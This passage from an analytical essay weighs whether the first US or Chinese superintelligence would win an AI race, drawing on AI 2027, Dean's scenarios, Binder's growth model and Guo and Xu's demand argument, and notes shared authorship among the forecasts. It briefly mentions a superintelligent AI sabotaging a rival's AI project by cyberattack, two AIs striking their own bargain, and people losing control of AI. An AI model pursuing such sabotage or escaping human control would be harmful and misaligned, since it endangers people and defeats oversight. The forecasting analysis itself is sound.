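Nearly every account of an American victory depends on this premise. The best argument for it is that a superintelligent AI could use existing computers to attack a rival country's AI project. If the attack kept the rival from ever finishing its own superintelligence, a three-month lead would become permanent, and the leader could take years to build factories. In Dean's slow branch, China's AI does this to the United States. Defence officials in AI 2027 worry that a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent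 "blind and defenseless", and China's leader fears that American AI could easily bring down his government.

Superintelligence might also need less industry than people do. It could design weapons that need little material, or direct existing factories and workers much better than human managers do. The growth rate might also keep rising, as Davidson argues, so an early lead would grow over time.

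The best argument against the premise comes partly from the scenarios themselves. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 is superintelligent by December 2027 and has had the equivalent of a century to think by mid-2028. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman at the start of 2028. This enormous lead does not give the United States a quick victory. In 2029 both countries have huge arsenals of new weapons, and they settle the contest with a treaty. Part of the reason may be that the two AIs prefer a bargain to a fight, but building the weapons also takes more than a year.

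Cyberattacks may also fail, as the first American attacks on DeepCent do in AI 2027. By 2028 the attackers would be much better, but China would have strong AI to help defend its systems. A few months' lead might not be enough to break in, do lasting damage and avoid retaliation with conventional or nuclear weapons.

Binder's model raises a different problem, because a robot economy needs AI that can do human work, which could exist well before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived two and a half years later, an industrial base that doubled every year would have grown almost sixfold in the meantime. China could begin building its robot economy only a few months after the United States, with more factories to start from. It could also withhold the magnets and batteries that the Rhodium Group identifies as weak points in other countries' supply chains.

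The United States leads in compute because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the best chips and memory, and the lead would shrink if those factories stopped. Manufacturing therefore matters before superintelligence as well as after it, but the manufacturing that matters beforehand is in a few specialized industries where China is behind.

Anthropic rejects the idea of a "finish line" and says that better AI alone isn't enough if China adopts slightly worse AI faster. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the first superintelligence decides the winner, although a large enough lead might be decisive in practice. That view is most plausible if takeoff takes months, the leader can disable its rival's AI, and nuclear weapons don't deter it from trying. No experiment or historical case tests all of these conditions together, so the view deserves less confidence than the compute estimates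 that support it.

### Weak demand and spare factories

Some economists doubt that China's factories would be such an advantage even in a slower race. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) argue that an industrial revolution needs strong demand as well as supply. High US wages give companies a strong reason to buy labour-saving machines. China has weak household demand, too many factories, high unemployment and falling prices. Automation would make some of these problems worse, and government borrowing for chips and AI has added to the country's debts.

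They also argue that the Communist Party can produce isolated successes, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, but not the long series of inventions that an industrial revolution requires. In their view, sustained invention needs independent courts, private investors willing to take risks, and open debate. They note that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism.

That historical claim is too strong. Few British adults could vote during the first industrial revolution, and imperial Germany led in chemicals and electrical engineering during the second. The Soviet Union fell far behind in computers, but it made more tanks than Germany during the Second World War despite a much poorer consumer economy. A military race might resemble wartime tank production more than the invention of the personal computer.

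The demand argument is strongest for the years before AI can do most human work. If Chinese workers earn a third as much as American workers, an equally priced robot that replaces one worker takes three times as long to pay for itself in China. Cheaper Chinese robots reduce that difference. Chinese companies still installed nine times as many industrial robots as American companies in 2025, though some of those purchases depended on subsidies.

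Once machines can build more machines, household demand matters much less, because most of the output goes to new factories, power plants and robots, or to the armed forces. Spare capacity could even help China, whose underused car factories could switch to making robots without reducing the supply of cars, while American factories would have to give up profitable production. In Binder's model, idle factories are among the first to expand when investors start bidding for machinery.

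Guo and Xu's argument therefore weakens scenarios in which China builds hundreds of millions of robots through ordinary commerce over a decade, such as Dean's, more than those in which superintelligence runs a crash programme. Even in Dean's scenario, the state could afford the robots because they are so cheap. Debt would be a more serious limit if the robots cost several times as much and the government also had to pay for chips and electricity.

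Guo and Xu cite the same compute shares that the AI Futures Project uses, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, so their article is not a separate check on the compute gap.

### The same authors, and a date chosen in advance

Several of the documents share authors, which makes their agreement weak evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote both AI 2027 and Plan A. Dean also made the compute forecast for AI 2027 and wrote the 2032 story. Alexander, who made the argument about the tenfold lead, belongs to the same group. He co-wrote AI 2027 and says on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A includes some of his writing, though he is not a listed author.

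Anthropic's paper and Amodei's two essays aren't independent of each other, because Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. *Android Dreams* was written independently but used *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 as models. The doubling-time estimates of Binder, Forethought and AI 2027 aren't independent either. Several of these documents conclude that an early, fast takeoff favours the United States, but together they reflect perhaps three or four separate judgments.

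Authors in the same group disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland predict different dates for automated AI research, and Kokotajlo did not accept Dean's explanation of how people lose control of AI. Dean helped write scenarios of both an American victory in 2027 and a Chinese victory in 2035. The outcomes differ mostly because of the change in timing, since his basic views about the two countries are much the same.

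Timing has so much influence because of how the scenarios are written. At a workshop they organized early in the work on AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked participants to choose their most likely year for superintelligence first and then imagine how the world would look if it arrived exactly then. Dean similarly suggests that people writing their own scenarios forecast how fast takeoff will be and, if they want two endings, split the story at the 30th and 70th percentiles of that forecast.

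With this method, the writer's choice of year and takeoff speed largely decides the winner. The year sets the compute gap and the number of robots, and the takeoff speed sets how long China has to use those robots. If AI 2027 had set its main story in 2030, which was then Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, and still assumed weak export controls, the story would have begun with almost no American lead.
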